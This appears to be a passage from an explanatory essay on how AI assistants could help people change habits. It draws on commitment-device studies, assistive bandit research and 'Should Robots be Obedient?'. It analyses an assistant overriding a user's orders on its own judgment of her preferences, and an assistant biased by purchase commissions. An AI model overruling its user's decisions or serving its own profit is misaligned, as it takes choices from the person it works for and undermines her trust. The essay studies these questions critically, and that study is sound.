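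Participants accurately predicted the payments' lasting effect. Yet in the three weeks between learning about the payments and receiving them, they cut down only 12% as much as the model predicts for people who act on such knowledge, and may not have cut down at all. The worker might likewise describe her habit accurately on Sunday and still follow it on Monday, so an assistant should offer to turn her answer into a standing order.

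The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody was paid to set them, but 78% of people with access to the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool. Most people who are content with their behavior would not pay to restrict it, so this willingness is better evidence of unwanted use than screen time alone. In the study's model, self-control problems account for 31% of use.

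People vary widely around that average. *Digital addiction*, a follow-up brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that imposed the same limit on everyone would annoy many people it could not help.

The brief also explains how a commitment can remain flexible. Some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. A short wait helps if temptation fades quickly, because the person is deciding about use a few minutes away instead of use right now. The drinker could ask his assistant one morning to hold every whiskey order for an hour and then check that he still wants it. He would still be free to drink, but his planner would have time to override the habit. We don't yet know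 how long such a delay should be.

An assistant that only mentioned limits would probably achieve less. The surveys guided participants in setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the researchers expect that just offering the limits would have had a smaller effect. Participants had also volunteered through online advertisements. Their well-being improved only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations with the payments and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the limits.

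### Matching the technique to the habit

*Leveraging cognitive neuroscience for making and breaking real-world habits* (Buabang, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on habit change. In their account, behavior depends on the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so an intervention could weaken the habit or strengthen goal-directed control. TUN's *Researchers Unveil Cognitive Blueprint for Forming and Undoing Habits* quotes Buabang on the techniques the review covers. The table's last column follows from the learning rules described earlier, not from trials of the techniques.

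| Technique | What the worker might do | When it should work |
|---|---|---|
| If-then plan | Decide in advance: "If I reach the counter, I will take fruit" | If the counter triggers a response, because the plan ties a new response to the same cue |
| Exposure therapy | Stand near the pastries without taking one | If the smell draws her, because it gradually stops predicting a pastry |
| Habit reversal therapy | Practice a competing action whenever she notices the urge | If the habit stores repetitions, because the competing action gains strength |
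| Contingency management | Earn a reward each time she takes fruit | If the habit stores rewards, because the cached value of fruit rises |
| Brain stimulation | Have a clinician alter the activity of the brain areas involved | If it shifts the balance toward planning |

The effect of ending a reward also depends on what the habit stores. Suppose the worker earns an extra 0.4 for each fruit and takes fruit for ten mornings, with the learning rate at 0.1. If her habit stores rewards, the cached value of fruit rises from 0.6 to 0.86, but the pastry's stays near 1 because she has not eaten any. Once the extra reward stops, the value of fruit falls back toward 0.6, and the pastry habit is as strong as before. If her habit stores repetitions, its strength after the same ten mornings is 0.65 for fruit and 0.35 for pastry, and the gap grows as long as she keeps taking fruit.

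Taking over the order entirely may leave her old habit in place in either case, because both stores change only through her own choices. If the assistant has fruit delivered to her desk for a month, she may go straight back to pastries on the first day the assistant is out of order. To change her habit as well as what she eats, the assistant has to let her make some of the choices.

Telling her that fruit would be better for her is unlikely to be enough. *If humans are ‘bundles of habits,’ can we take control of them?* (Buabang, 2025) cites a review which found that understanding the benefits of a change plays only a minor role in whether people make it. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, 2024) acknowledges some disagreement about how much habits matter outside the laboratory.

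### Helping people who are still finding out what they like

So far, the worker has known what both foods are worth to her. A new colleague may not, so her early choices will partly be experiments. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study how a robot could help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average rewards. In their version, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to deliver, and only the person experiences the reward.

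If she already knows what she likes and makes only random mistakes, the robot can deliver whatever she has asked for most often. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long it helps her. The same rule can fail permanently when she is still learning. Suppose the new colleague knows that pastries are worth 0.5 to her. Fruit would be worth 0.6 on average, but the one piece she tried was unripe. She goes back to pastries, the robot copies her, and neither learns that fruit is better on average.

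Chan and colleagues prove that a different robot avoids this trap if the person most often asks for whatever has given her the best average reward so far. This robot delivers her most frequent request, except that it occasionally delivers each of the other options, less and less often as time passes. In the good strategies they computed for a related problem, the robot first gave the person a range of experiences, then watched what she chose, and finally delivered what seemed best.

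They also found that someone who chooses badly on her own can be easy to help. One example is a person who repeats her choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. She never settles on the best option, but each request reveals whether the last result was good. With the right robot, she can do as well as an ideal learner.

The study does not model habits, but a habit that stores repetitions would be close to the opposite case. The worker asks for a pastry whether the last one was good or bad, so an assistant that saw only her requests could not learn her reward, even by experimenting with her breakfast. It would need another signal, such as her grimace. Copying her most frequent request would be worse still. If she asked for pastries on 68 of 70 mornings and then asked only for fruit, the assistant would keep bringing pastries for about another 66 mornings.

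### When disobedience helps and when it does harm

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine when a robot should refuse an order. In their model, a person who knows what she wants gives an order at each step but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot infers her preferences from all her orders so far and may do something else. Its advantage is

advantage = expected reward from the robot's action − expected reward from her order

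Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of a person, acting on its best estimate of her preferences, never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys her, and does better if she is fallible. In the long run, it obeys only her correct orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain over the obedient robot, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are weaker evidence of them.

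The result depends on the model being correct. In simulations where the robot's model left out some things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, the worker might be buying the pastry for a friend, while the assistant considers only how much she likes the taste. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

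Leaving out habit does a different kind of harm. Over the ten mornings after the worker's taste changed, an obedient assistant would have given her a total reward of 1.2, all from the two pieces of fruit she ordered. A planner-only assistant would have inferred from her long record that she prefers pastries, treated the two fruit orders as slips even though they were the only orders that matched her new taste, and brought ten pastries, for a total of 0. An assistant that had identified the habit could have brought fruit every day, for a total of 6.0.

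Milli and colleagues suggest a test for a faulty model. The robot obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulations) and checks whether its model could explain each one by some preference. If the model often fails to, the robot keeps obeying. This test would not catch a model that leaves out habit, because the model could explain every order for a pastry by a preference for pastries. Researchers are still working on when robots should refuse, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for it.

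### Autonomy, reversibility and profit

The calculation with p includes only how good the breakfast is. The worker may also mind being overruled, even if she prefers the fruit. If being overruled makes the outcome worse for her by 0.2, overriding beats serving only when p is above 0.55, instead of 0.32. But if the decision is hers by right, the assistant may not take it from her even to give her a better breakfast. A standing order that she set up herself avoids this objection, because the assistant is carrying out her own instruction.

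The calculation also treats every mistake as lasting one morning. That is reasonable for breakfast, but not if the assistant mistakes her gym visits for a stale habit and cancels a membership she can't get back at the same price. Overriding can also make mistakes harder to detect. Once fruit arrives automatically, the log no longer shows what she would have chosen, so the assistant can learn it was wrong only if she complains.

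An assistant that profits from a habit has a reason to leave it alone. If it earns a commission worth 0.3 for each pastry and gives this the same weight as her reward, it will prefer serving to overriding until p reaches 0.66. It will also ask only when p is above 0.17, instead of 0.08. With a commission of 0.6, it will never ask. A single order would not reveal the bias, because an honest assistant would also order the pastry when p is low enough.

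Phone apps already raise this problem, because a platform can profit from use that people would rather avoid. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that in March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that when Meta launched Muse in September, it promised to keep users' conversations away from advertising. That promise would not rule out earning a commission on purchases the agent makes, such as pastries.

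### Agents that already shop and send messages

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, already do some of what the worker's assistant does. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, 2026, says that dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. A dot that learned only from the worker's orders would infer that pastries matter to her.

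For now, approvals limit the damage such a mistake could cause. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that dots use read-only tools to look through connected apps for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), users can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, and a new activity view lets them stop or redirect a dot's work.

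Such requests may be little burden to users. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) wrote that, after a few days with a dot, its requests for access to other tools felt natural, not like annoying interruptions. This is one reviewer's impression of a new product, and the requests concerned permissions rather than what the reviewer wanted.

Approval can become a habit too. If the assistant asks "Order your usual pastry?" every morning, the worker may tap "yes" on the sixty-first morning without reading the question. Her answer would then be no better evidence of what she wants than her reach for the tray. The assistant could ask less often, show both foods without marking either as the usual one, and change their order on the screen. If she keeps tapping the same spot whichever food is there, it should stop treating her taps as answers and ask another way.
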